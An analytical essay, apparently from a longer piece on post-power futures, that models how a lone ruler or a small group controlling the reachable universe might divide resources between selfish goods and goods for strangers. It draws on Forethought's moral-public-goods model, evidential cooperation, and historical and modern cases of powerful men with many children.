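The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will cool to a floor of about $10^{-30}$ degrees, and each joule could then erase some $10^{30}$ times as many bits. On this reasoning, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could today. Waiting any longer would gain nothing, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might start sooner, at around $10^{-8}$ degrees, some 270 billion years from now, because quantum effects limit the hardware below that temperature. Starting then would still multiply the computation by a few hundred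 million, and a ruler who slept through the wait would not notice it.

If the argument is right, a ruler with limited wants needs even less matter. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that civilisations with bounded wants could stay home and eventually satisfy them with local resources. A ruler who wanted the longest possible life would still collect everything but leave most of it unused for hundreds of billions of years.

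Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the waiting is pointless. In their view, the original argument assumes that a computer has to dump its entropy, or disorder, into the background radiation. But it could use any system that is not yet as disordered as it could be. Take two objects at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the entropy into the colder object until the temperatures are equal. If the pair starts with entropy $S$ and could hold at most $S_{\max}$, the number of bits it can erase is

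$$\frac{S_{\max} - S}{k \ln 2}.$$

This formula doesn't include the temperature of the sky, so its result is the same now as in a trillion years. Today's universe is full of such differences, including the one between hot stars and cold space.

Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all accessible matter and used up the order in it, such as differences in temperature. Even matter with no useful energy left could form the wall of an insulated box that traps some of the background radiation. As the sky cools, boxes sealed at different times hold radiation at different temperatures, and an engine can run on the difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize as much of it as possible, including parts that otherwise look worthless. The same reasoning applies to any project that needs this kind of order, and they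 give galaxy-sized art as an example.

Their criticism seems right about ordinary thermodynamics, but they caution that their model leaves out features of the real universe that could undermine both sides. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have attacked aestivation on thermodynamic and opportunity-cost grounds. For a ruler's subjects, the criticism has mixed implications. It removes a reason to leave galaxies idle for hundreds of billions of years, but it also gives a life-maximising ruler a stronger motive to take them all.

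### How much a hoarder could bring home

Fuel can extend a ruler's life only if it reaches the place where the ruler lives. Ord points out that even at the speed of light, a ship can travel at most half the radius of the reachable universe and still get back. Around 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within that distance. A ruler who stays near Earth can't use the other 18 billion to live longer.

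Transport would use up much of the rest. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, with perfect conversion of mass into energy, about 8% of the reachable mass could arrive at a home supercluster. If dark matter and thin gas can't power the journey, the amount that arrives falls by a factor of about a hundred.

Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, works out a more modest plan, in which a civilisation encloses stars in collectors and uses their own light to propel them back to it. The best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the mass of the Sun. Heavier stars tend to burn out on the way, and lighter ones are too dim to accelerate fast enough to overcome the expansion of the universe. At a tenth of the speed of light, the civilisation could gather stars from up to about 160 million light years away. Thirty billion years from now, the region around the Milky Way would have several thousand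 times as much starlight as otherwise. But the stars would come from only about a millionth of the volume of the reachable universe.

*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that no known technology can move stars, and recommends moving the civilisation to a rich cluster of galaxies instead. The Virgo cluster has around a thousand galaxies.

A ruler would have reason to fear people close to home. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Sandberg which indicates that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years, so old age is not what ends most reigns. But settlers sent from Earth to the farthest 18 billion galaxies could never return or send back weapons or messages, so keeping those galaxies empty would not make a frightened ruler any safer. A ruler who cared only about living as long as possible could let the settlers fill them with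 happy people, and would give up only the first few probes.

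## An economic model of a dictator's spending

One star could keep a ruler and a large court comfortable for far longer than the universe has existed, so one might expect the other stars to go to other people. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the economic argument for this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants. Selfish wants usually have steeply diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of resources adds less satisfaction than the one before. The returns on altruistic wants diminish more slowly, and some may not diminish at all, so that helping the billionth person matters as much as helping the first. As people get richer, the next selfish purchase is worth less and less to them, until even a faint wish to help strangers outweighs it and they spend all further money on strangers.

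Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources would go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, but doubt that these must be altruistic. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Another might want ever more shrines to their own image, or more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. MacAskill's example in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is "collecting galaxies like stamps". As weak evidence that great wealth does not exhaust selfish wants, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year.

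Some of these wants are odd for a lone ruler, who has no rival to outdo. Few people want to collect huge numbers of near-identical things, and to most people one galaxy is much like another. But even a faint selfish want could matter, because the ruler's concern for strangers in distant galaxies may be very faint too. Once the ruler has every comfort, he or she could devote nearly everything else to whichever of the two wants is stronger.

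### Three ways to spend 100 trillion dollars

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) contains a simple model of this contest, with three kinds of goods. *Basics* are things like food, shelter and luxuries for one's own body. *Self-sims* are goods that only one person values, such as simulations of that person. *Consensium* is whatever everyone values at least a little, such as new civilisations of happy people. If a person spends $x$ dollars on basics and $y$ on self-sims, and everyone together spends $g$ on consensium, that person's utility is

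$$u = \sqrt{x} + 0.025\,y + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g.$$

Utility in this model measures how much the dictator likes the outcome, which may not match how good the outcome is. The dictator has 100 trillion dollars to spend. Forethought chose the numbers only as an illustration.

To see how a dictator would spend the money, compare what one more dollar adds in each use. On self-sims it always adds 0.025, and on consensium it always adds $5 \times 10^{-12}$. On basics it adds the derivative of $\sqrt{x}$, which shrinks as spending grows. Basics and self-sims are equally attractive when

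$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = 0.025, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 400.$$

The dictator therefore spends 400 dollars on basics and the rest on self-sims. The dictator spends nothing on consensium, because a dollar spent on it is always worth five billion times less to the dictator than a dollar spent on self-sims.

If the money is instead divided equally among ten billion people who do not coordinate, each has 10,000 dollars and reasons as the dictator did, spending 400 on basics and 9,600 on self-sims. Together they spend 4 trillion dollars on basics, 96 trillion on self-sims and still nothing on consensium.

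Suppose instead that the ten billion people agree to act together, so that when one puts a dollar into consensium, they all do. Each dollar a person gives up then buys ten billion dollars' worth of consensium, which adds $10^{10} \times 5 \times 10^{-12} = 0.05$ to everyone's utility, twice what a dollar of self-sims adds. The utility from another dollar of basics, $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, falls to 0.05 at 100 dollars, so everyone spends 100 dollars on basics and puts the other 9,900 into consensium.

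| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | 400 dollars | almost 100 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | 4 trillion | 96 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | 1 trillion | 0 | 99 trillion |

Everyone in the crowd gains from the agreement. Without it, each person's utility is $20 + 240 = 260$. With it, each gets 10 from basics and 495 from consensium, or 505 in total. The people in the last row are no more altruistic than those in the first two.

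Forethought calls goods like consensium *moral public goods*. Many people want such a good to exist for moral reasons, and each of them benefits just as much no matter who pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did too. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines nobles who care very little about the poor but are still better off, by their own values, under a heavy tax that redistributes their wealth, because each noble pays only one share of the tax but values what all the shares achieve.

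However, each person would do even better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept paying, which would give them a utility of about 755. A dictator has no such incentive, but also has nobody to share the cost with.

Self-sims make a surprisingly large difference to the dictator. If the dictator had no interest in them, basics would compete with consensium directly, and the next dollar of basics would be worth more until

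$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = 5 \times 10^{-12}, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 10^{22}.$$

With 100 trillion dollars, the dictator would spend everything on basics. But if that sum represents the Earth's resources, a dictator who used the Sun's whole output would have two billion times as much, or roughly $2 \times 10^{23}$ dollars, and would give away 95% of it. With the resources of the reachable universe, the dictator would keep a negligible share for basics. The satiation argument therefore works in this model, even though the dictator cares so little about strangers. But if the model includes self-sims again, the dictator gives away nothing, however large the fortune.

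### How many rulers it takes

The same comparison shows how large a group has to be. Let $a$ be what a dollar of self-sims adds to a person's utility and $c$ what a dollar of consensium adds. If $N$ people each move one dollar from self-sims to consensium, each of them loses $a$ and gains $Nc$. The deal is worth making when

$$Nc > a, \quad \text{or} \quad N > \frac{a}{c}.$$

A group funds consensium only if it has more members than the ratio of how much each member values a dollar spent on self-sims to how much they value a dollar spent on consensium. In Forethought's example, this ratio is $0.025 / (5 \times 10^{-12})$, or five billion, so a group of ten billion is large enough but a group of four billion is not. A dictator is a group of one, and so funds consensium only if the ratio is below 1, which means valuing a dollar spent on happy strangers more than a dollar spent on self-sims.

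Suppose ten rulers each own a tenth of everything, leaving basics aside, and a tenth spent on self-sims is worth 10 to its owner. If each ruler prefers self-sims to consensium by a ratio of 5, pooling all their resources for consensium gives each of them $100/5 = 20$, twice what they would get from spending their own shares on self-sims. Even if only six pooled their shares, each would get $60/5 = 12$, though the four who refused would get the same 12 on top of the 10 from their own self-sims.

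At a ratio of 1,000, pooling everything would give each ruler only $100/1{,}000 = 0.1$, a hundredth of what they would get by spending their own share on themselves. None of them would want that deal, so a contract would not help. Pooling would benefit them only if more than a thousand rulers shared the preference.

Forethought tentatively finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. In nonplus's scenario, where fewer than 25 people control the future, every member would need a ratio below 25. Nobody has measured these ratios, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since no one has ever had to choose between a galaxy of copies of themselves and a galaxy of strangers. But if Forethought's guesses are even roughly right, a small group would behave much like a dictator.

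A group that is large enough can still fail to agree. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone, which Forethought thinks is the best approach, but ten rulers have no government above them. They could sign an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. If it requires all ten signatures, nobody can benefit by holding out, because one refusal cancels the deal. But even if each ruler independently had a 95% chance of signing, the contract would take effect only about 60% of the time. Requiring nine signatures would make it more likely to take effect, but each ruler could then hope to be the one who isn't needed.

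In one of Forethought's examples of how this can fail in large groups, 1,000 people value consensium 1% as much as self-sims, and the contract needs 90% of them to sign. It goes through about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium only 0.001% as much as self-sims, the chance falls to 0.001%, although a successful deal would give each signatory $900 worth of value for one dollar. Someone who expected such a contract might even alter their own mind to stop valuing consensium, so that they would be left out of the deal while others paid. Ten rulers who know each other well should find it easier to agree than 100 million strangers, but they could also alter their minds to avoid paying.

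Having a few rulers also creates a danger that a single ruler does not, because one could threaten to create something another hates unless the other hands over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. The rulers might also agree to fund something other than happy strangers. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a dollar of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a dollar of consensium at 0.0001, in a world of ten billion people, a billion of whom share the nationalist's loyalty. Joining the billion to fund the nation is worth $10^9 \times 0.01$, or ten million, while joining all ten billion to fund consensium is worth only one million. If ten such nationalists from one country ruled the universe, all ten would value both the national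 cause and happy strangers, but the national cause would be worth 100 times as much to them.

### Preferences with other shapes

The starkest results come from assuming that people value both self-sims and consensium linearly. Under some of the other assumptions Forethought tried, the dictator's results are much better. The table shows the share of all resources that goes to consensium under four of these assumptions, each with ten billion people in the crowd.

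| Preferences | Dictator | Crowd, no coordination | Crowd that coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root for both kinds of good | 1% | about one part in a trillion | nearly 100% |
| Logarithmic for selfish goods, linear for consensium | 99.8% | 0 | 99.8% |
| Selfish wants stop at one galaxy each | nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed share of 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For the first row, let $x$ be what a person spends on all their selfish goods and let utility be $\sqrt{x} + k\sqrt{g}$. Setting the value of the next dollar equal in both uses gives the ratio of total consensium spending to total selfish spending. It is

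$$k^2 \ \text{for a dictator}, \qquad \frac{k^2}{N} \ \text{without coordination}, \qquad k^2 N \ \text{with it}.$$

The table uses $k = 0.1$. An uncoordinated crowd gives less than a dictator because its money is spread over many people, each of whom still has pressing wants. Coordination more than makes up for this, because each person's dollar then brings in $N$ dollars. Ten rulers with the same preferences would give about 9% if they coordinated and 0.1% if they did not. A small group that coordinates therefore gives an amount between those of a dictator and a coordinated crowd, unlike in the linear model, where the result is all or nothing.

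The logarithmic case is the most encouraging for a dictatorship. With utility $\ln(x+1) + (5 \times 10^{-12})g$ and the same 100 trillion dollars, the next dollar of selfish spending adds $1/(x+1)$, so the dictator keeps about 200 billion dollars and gives away the rest. A coordinated crowd would keep 19 dollars per person, or 190 billion in total. The dictator gives almost exactly as much as the crowd, despite caring no more about strangers than the dictator who gave nothing.

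In the third row, each person wants one galaxy for themselves and nothing more for selfish reasons, and values consensium too little for coordination to change their mind. Ten billion people would keep half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, while a dictator would keep one. Forethought uses a more abstract version of this example to show that spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods even when people can coordinate. If coordination made consensium more attractive than a person's own galaxy, the result would reverse, because the ten billion would give away everything. If people wanted far less than a galaxy each, the ten billion and the dictator would give away similar amounts.

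The fixed share may be the closest match to how people behave now. Forethought notes that people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely move much of their spending to it. One explanation is that people act as if a selfish negotiator and an altruistic one split their budget. A ruler who gave 1% would still fill 200 million galaxies. This would be much like future C, with 1% of the value of a full universe on the total view.

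But the split depends on what the two negotiators want. Forethought says that if the selfish side has logarithmic returns and the altruistic side has linear ones, the altruistic share grows with the budget. With equal bargaining power and $100 trillion, the altruistic share would be about 97%. People's present giving is therefore a poor guide to what they would do with a universe, even if something like this bargain explains both.

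Forethought has two kinds of reason for expecting linear preferences in the far future, but neither gives much reason to expect a dictator who values self-sims linearly. The first is that people whose wants can be satisfied would trade away distant, risky resources to people whose wants cannot. A lone ruler has nobody to trade with, which also rules out bargains such as altruists buying computing power from people who mainly want status. The second is theoretical: separability and the size of the universe both favour valuing extra people linearly. These are arguments about what is good, so if they persuaded a ruler of anything, it would be to value consensium linearly, which would support the satiation argument. The case for linear self-sims is that such preferences are coherent and a few people might have them. The model takes preferences as given, so it doesn't address whether the character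 of people who seize power makes them unusually likely to be among those few.

### Cooperation with distant strangers

Even a dictator with no partners on Earth might have some elsewhere. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) proposed that people can cooperate with others they could never contact. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

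The idea builds on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the players are two computers running the same program. Neither can influence the other, but they will make the same choice, so if one cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one has taken them, so under this theory each computer should cooperate. Under standard causal decision theory, only the effects of an action count, so each should betray the other.

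If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many other dictators deciding what to do with their own regions, and some of them think much like this one. How this dictator spends a dollar is therefore evidence of how those others spend theirs. This dictator does not care about self-sims of the others, but places a little value on any consensium they make.

Suppose $M$ agents elsewhere make the same choice as the dictator. A fraction $q$ of them would make consensium that the dictator values. Another fraction, $p$, are exact copies, whose self-sims the dictator values as much as their own. If everyone moves a dollar to consensium, the dictator gains $qMc$ and loses $pMa$. The move is worthwhile when

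$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{a}{c}.$$

With the numbers in Forethought's model, there must be more than five billion agents who share the taste for consensium for every exact copy. If the dictator cares only about self-sims they created personally, copies made by others don't count, and the dictator needs only about 500 billion partners at a correlation of 1%. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed $10^{30}$, which would be enough to persuade almost anyone who cared about strangers at all.

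This kind of cooperation also removes the temptation to free-ride, because a dictator who decides to leave the spending to the others gets evidence that they have decided the same. The number of rulers on Earth hardly matters, because nearly all the partners are elsewhere.

The conclusion holds only if the dictator thinks that the universe contains enough similar agents and treats evidence about their choices as a reason to act. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of contributions from every part of the universe. A dictator who would instead be satisfied once there were plenty of happy people *somewhere* might conclude that a large universe already has enough of them. Treutlein shows that gains from trade depend on how likely an agent thinks it is that others have different values. An agent who is certain that all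 the others share its values has nobody to trade with. In an example with two types of agent and square-root returns, halving the probability an agent gives to meeting the other type cuts the gains to roughly a quarter.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If so, a vain dictator's choices would be evidence mostly about the choices of their own copies, who all want the same self-sims. This has the same effect in the formula as raising $p$. Forethought's writers disagree about how closely values correlate with ways of deciding, and so about how large the multiplier is.

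A dictator who doubted evidential decision theory might follow it anyway. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that with enough correlated agents, an altruist has far more at stake if the evidential theory is true than if the causal one is, so an altruist who is unsure should act as the evidential theory recommends. This argument assumes altruism, and a dictator who wants self-sims has very little. A large enough multiplier could in principle make up for that, but the dictator would have to give away a universe they already own because of a contested theory about agents they will never observe. It seems unlikely that many people would do this without a strong prior interest in the philosophy.

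### What the copies are worth

All of this describes what rulers would choose, not how good the resulting future would be. On the total view, a dictator who spends everything on self-sims could still produce an excellent future, because the welfare of happy copies counts in full.

Suppose that a dollar of self-sims produces a fraction $e$ of the welfare that a dollar of consensium does. Ignoring the welfare from basics, the dictator's 100 trillion dollars produce $100e$ units of welfare, compared with 99 for the coordinated crowd. If the copies are as happy as other people and cost the same to run, $e$ is 1 and the dictator does slightly better than the crowd, because the crowd spent a trillion dollars on basics. If $e$ is a tenth, the dictator's future has about a tenth of the value of the crowd's.

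$10^{30}$ copies at welfare 50 would be worth the same as future B, the full universe of different people. At welfare 5 they would be worth a tenth as much. The result would be as bad as hoarding 99% of the resources only if welfare fell to 0.5, barely better than a neutral life, and even then it would be vastly better than the small court. A ruler who wants as much personal bliss as possible, in one enormously long life, also adds to total welfare, because the ruler's own happiness counts.

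There are reasons to expect $e$ to be below 1. The dictator wants copies of a particular human being, and human minds may be an inefficient way to turn energy into happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the best experiences might be so alien that nobody could have them without ceasing to be the person they were. A dictator who insisted on remaining recognisable would have to forgo them. The dictator might also prefer to simulate victories and applause rather than contentment, and might fill those simulations with servants and defeated enemies whose lives go badly.

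Other linear wants don't produce minds. Galaxies kept as collector's items, shrines that nobody visits and artworks the size of galaxies add nothing to the total unless somebody enjoys them. In the model, copies and shrines both count as self-sims because only one person values them. On the total view, whether a dictator wants copies or shrines could determine almost all of the universe's value.

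Consensium may also have no value. Forethought defines it by what people agree on, and people might agree to leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which Forethought assigns zero value, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which it assigns negative value. It assigns personal consumption a weak positive value. If a coordinated crowd chose nature preserves, a dictator who filled the universe with happy copies of himself would produce a far better outcome on the total view.

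## Kings and founders with very many children

The self-sims in Forethought's model don't exist yet, but rulers have always been able to make people who take after them by having children. If a ruler's wish for descendants kept growing with their resources, they might fill the galaxies with descendants even without caring about strangers. On the total view, happy descendants would count in full, just as happy copies would.

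### Power and children before contraception

The best-known evidence that power leads to more children comes from *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), in which the American anthropologist Laura Betzig compared how more than a hundred politically independent societies settled conflicts. She counted a society as despotic if the person at the top could use that position to bias the result. More powerful men had access to more women and fathered more children, and the gap was wider where the powerless had no way to leave.

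Nielsen (2003), in *The Ecological-Evolutionary Typology of Human Societies and the Evolution of Social Inequality*, sorted Betzig's data by how people got their food. Of the 83 societies with usable data, 14 were despotic, and nine of those worked metal but farmed without ploughs. In 45.5% of societies of that kind, the leading man had more than 100 wives and concubines. Societies with ploughs generally produced more, but in most of them he had three or fewer. The harem figures cover only 77 societies, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

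The largest families grew as economies did. Betzig (2012), in *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success*, puts the maximum for a man at 15 or 16 children among hunter-gatherers and 80 or 85 among people who herded and gardened. Emperors in the first civilisations, from Mesopotamia to Peru, had hundreds. But the number of people under one ruler grew much faster than the number of his children. A band of hunter-gatherers has a few dozen members, while the Inca emperor ruled about ten million people. That is hundreds of thousands of times as many people as the leader of a band had under him, but the emperor had perhaps only a few dozen times as many children as the most prolific hunter.

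Data on ordinary men suggest the same kind of diminishing returns. Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2018), in *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, collected 11,813 records from 29 populations, from foragers to farmers. On average, 1% more wealth per wife went with only about 0.08% more reproductive success. If that held over any range, a man with a million times the wealth and the same number of wives would have

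$$(10^6)^{0.08} \approx 3$$

times as many children. Extra wives helped more, but in nearly all the populations, doubling both a man's wives and his wealth less than doubled his children. Ross and colleagues conclude that this is one reason why very rich men have fewer wives than their wealth would predict.

### Moulay Ismail's harem

Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is the usual example of a man who used power to have very many children. *Guinness World Records* credits him with 888 children. A French diplomat, Dominique Busnot, reported that by 1704 Ismail had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Allowing for daughters, that means about 1,171 children in 32 years.

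Some researchers thought this was biologically impossible. To check, *The Case of Moulay Ismael* (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014) simulated a harem of 504 women, each at a random point in her cycle. The program took pregnant women out of the pool for 18 months and allowed for miscarriages, child deaths, a taboo on sex during menstruation and some ability to notice when a woman was fertile. Researchers disagree about how likely conception is on each day of the cycle, so the paper used three published sets of estimates.

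| Conception estimates | Sex per day needed for 1,171 children | Children from sex once a day | The same, with sperm quality falling with age | Harem size beyond which children stop increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox-Weinberg | 1.43 | 802 | 617 | 70 |
| Barrett-Marshall | 1.63 | 713 | 547 | 65 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | 1,387 | 1,066 | 110 |

Oberzaucher and Grammer conclude that the reports could be true. They favour the Jöchle estimates, which come from wartime pregnancies among soldiers' wives and from pregnancies after rape. Jöchle inferred that rare or emotionally intense sex might trigger ovulation, but the evidence for this is thin. On the other two sets of estimates, the ruler would have needed sex about three times every two days for 32 years. Oberzaucher and Grammer did choose cautious values for the other inputs, such as child mortality. The reported number of children therefore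 seems possible but far from certain.

The last column is better evidence of what he wanted. He needed at most 110 women to have as many children as he could father, but he kept about 500. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have wanted to keep the rest away from other men. According to Busnot, midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth, and concubines had to leave the harem at 30, when most could still have had children. A man trying to have as many descendants as possible would have done neither, especially since the daughters could have given him thousands of grandchildren.

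His harem may have made Morocco's population smaller. If 504 women had 1,171 children, they averaged 2.3 each, and the real average must have been lower because new women replaced those who left. Women without contraception commonly have five or more. The concubines would probably have had more children, and certainly more surviving daughters, if they had married ordinary men. A ruler with a thousand children can therefore leave fewer people in the world than a childless one, which matters on the total view.

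Many royal children also died young. *The offspring sex ratio at birth in one of the largest human harems* draws on historians who credit Fath-Ali Shah of Persia with 260 children, 159 of whom died before he did. It is unclear how the historians got these numbers.

### The lineage attributed to Genghis Khan

How many children a ruler has matters less in the long run than what those children do. The most famous case is a cluster of very similar Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son almost unchanged. Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003) tested 2,123 Asian men for *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* and found the cluster in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. About 8% of men in the region had one of these chromosomes, which would be about 16 million men, or 0.5% of the world's total.

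Zerjal and colleagues estimated from the small differences within the cluster that its common ancestor lived about 1,000 years ago, probably in Mongolia. For the lineage to become so common, its share of the population would have had to grow by a factor of 1.36 in each of 34 generations, or about 35,000-fold altogether. They calculated that chance could not explain this. They proposed that Genghis Khan and his close male relatives had carried the chromosome, and that their descendants had spread it by ruling large parts of Asia for centuries. Part of the evidence was that many Hazara men in Pakistan carry it, and many Hazaras consider themselves direct descendants of Genghis Khan.

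The claim is much weaker now. Hawks, in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde*, describes a 2018 study by Lan-Hai Wei and collaborators, who used data from more than 18,000 people and moved the common ancestor back to about 2,500 years ago. If they are right, ordinary Mongols already shared the lineage and carried it with them during the conquests. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* proposes a different lineage for Genghis Khan, based on graves in eastern Mongolia that it attributes to the imperial family.

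In 2026, Hawks and his colleagues published DNA from four tombs of the Golden Horde, the part of the Mongol Empire that Genghis Khan's eldest son founded. All three men in the tombs had Y chromosomes from the cluster, but their branch is less common today than the main one, according to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire's genetics*. Nobody has found Genghis Khan's grave or DNA from anyone known to be his close relative, so the question remains open.

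Even the original version of the story would not show that he wanted 16 million male-line descendants. The geneticist Mark Jobling told ZME Science that plenty of men have many sons by chance, but that their sons don't normally go on to have many sons. For the sons to do so, a social system has to keep giving the family power. The Mongols also often slaughtered the people they conquered, which shrank the population but helped increase the lineage's share of it.

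### Wanting children and wanting descendants

Natural selection favoured desires that led to surviving children in the conditions where humans evolved. Those desires did not have to include a wish for as many descendants as possible. A man who wanted sex and loved whatever children resulted would have had plenty of them, since he had no reliable way to prevent pregnancy.

These desires would lead a ruler who controls galaxies to use them very differently. Sex takes few resources and, with contraception, need not produce children. A ruler who wants an heir needs only one or two capable children. A ruler who wants status may try to have more wives or sons than any rival, but has no need to once there are no rivals. Only a ruler who wants as many descendants as possible would keep using up galaxies. Moulay Ismail's behaviour fits a desire for sex, sons and status much better than a desire for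 as many descendants as possible.

Before contraception, the desires were hard to tell apart, because powerful men who pursued any of them had many children. They are easier to tell apart in modern societies. A survey of men in Quebec, published in 1993 by the anthropologist Daniel Pérusse, found that those with higher status had more sex with more partners. They did not have more children, though they probably would have without contraception.

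Richer people sometimes have more children. In Sweden, the demographer Martin Kolk found that men who had earned more over their lives had more children on average, partly because poor men were more likely to have none. Women who had earned more had fewer children on average if they were born around 1940, but more if they were born around 1970. But these are differences between having zero, two or three children, not hundreds. Across countries, wealth has been associated with much smaller families. South Korea is many times richer than it was in 1960, and its fertility rate has fallen from about six children per woman to 0.75 in 2024.

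Billionaires could easily have more children than they do. Surrogacy in the United States costs very roughly $150,000 per child, so a billion dollars would pay for more than 6,000 births. Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and Mark Zuckerberg each have three children. They have other things to do, and perhaps they want to know their children well, which limits how many they can have. A ruler who lived for millions of years would have more time for each child, but nothing in these billionaires' behaviour suggests that their wish for children keeps growing with their wealth.

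### Founders who want more people

A few rich men are exceptions. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, wrote in July 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries, most of them through sperm donation. Kurir's *Rusija ga progoni, Dubai štiti, ima više od 100 dece* repeats the figure. Durov said he started donating to help a friend and continued after a clinic told him good donors were scarce. A Moscow clinic has since offered fertility treatment with his sperm at his expense.

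In June 2025 Durov told the French magazine *Le Point* that all his children, including the six he has had with three partners, would share his fortune equally but would not have access to it for 30 years. If the fortune is about $14 billion and there are 106 children, each would get around $130 million. The plan may face legal problems. In Верпета's *Юрист объяснила, имеют ли право рожденные с помощью ЭКО от Дурова* (2026), the lawyer Maria Yarmush explains that under Russian law a sperm donor is not the legal father unless he chooses to acknowledge the child. A will can usually name people who are not legally related, so this rule matters most if Durov's will fails.

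Durov is the clearest case here of a man who has used new technology to have far more children than he could raise, and who intends to give them equal shares. But donating sperm takes little effort, and the couples who wanted a baby do most of the work of having and raising it. His case is therefore much weaker evidence that he would give up something he valued to have a thousand more.

Xu Bo, a Chinese video-game billionaire, seems to have gone further. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that, according to his company, he had more than 100 children through surrogates in the United States. Like Moulay Ismail, he wanted sons. Two years earlier he had told a Los Angeles court that he hoped for about 20 boys who might one day take over his business. The judge refused to make him the legal parent of several more children, but a ruler would not need a judge's approval.

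Elon Musk has at least 14 known children. In 2022 he wrote that he was doing his best to help with the "underpopulation crisis", and called falling birth rates the biggest danger to civilisation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that he had told one of the children's mothers they would need surrogates to reach a "legion" of children before the apocalypse. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars, and described the company's mission as extending consciousness and life to the stars.

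Musk has put most of his money into rockets, cars and AI. The Musk Foundation gave $10 million for population research at the University of Texas at Austin, which was less than 0.01% of his fortune. Rockets might do more for the long-run population than any grant, but SpaceX also earns him money, so his investment in it does not show how much he would pay for extra people. His worry about collapse would also be satisfied if the population stopped falling. His talk of consciousness and the stars is closer to a scope-sensitive preference, which keeps growing with the number of people or things affected, though he has not said that he wants as many minds as possible.

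Jeff Bezos, who has four children, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in a 2023 interview that he would love to see a trillion people living in the solar system, because there would then be a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins alive at any time. Most of the trillion would live in giant space stations. In October 2025 he told an audience in Turin that he expected millions of people to live in space within a couple of decades.

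In 2017 Bezos said he was selling about a billion dollars of Amazon stock a year to fund this vision through his rocket company, Blue Origin. The company builds rockets and a lunar lander, and leaves it to later generations to build the stations and have the children. His reason for wanting a trillion people has nothing to do with his own descendants. It could also justify a larger population, since each extra trillion people would bring another thousand Mozarts, but not if a thousand are already as many as anyone could listen to. A trillion people would be only one part in $10^{18}$ of the $10^{30}$ in future B.

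These men are a very small and unusual sample, but they show that some rich founders want many children, others want many people to exist, and a person can want one without the other. They might also resemble a future ruler more than the average billionaire does, since very ambitious people are more likely to seek enormous power.

### How fast families could fill the universe

If a ruler allowed it, ordinary population growth could produce huge numbers surprisingly quickly. Going from $10^{10}$ people, slightly more than are alive now, to $10^{30}$ takes

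$$\log_2\left(\frac{10^{30}}{10^{10}}\right) = \log_2\left(10^{20}\right) \approx 66.4$$

doublings. If every couple had four children who survived and had families of their own, the population would double each generation. At 30 years per generation, it would get there in about 2,000 years.

More generally, if women have $f$ children each and nobody dies young, the population changes by a factor of $f/2$ per generation. (The real replacement level is about 2.1, because some children die and slightly more boys than girls are born.)

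| Children per woman | Change per generation | Result, starting from $10^{10}$ people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | doubles | $10^{30}$ after about 2,000 years |
| 3 | grows by 50% | $10^{30}$ after about 3,400 years |
| 2.2 | grows by 10% | $10^{30}$ after about 14,500 years |
| 2 | stays the same | $10^{10}$ forever |
| 1.5 | shrinks by 25% | one person left after about 2,400 years |
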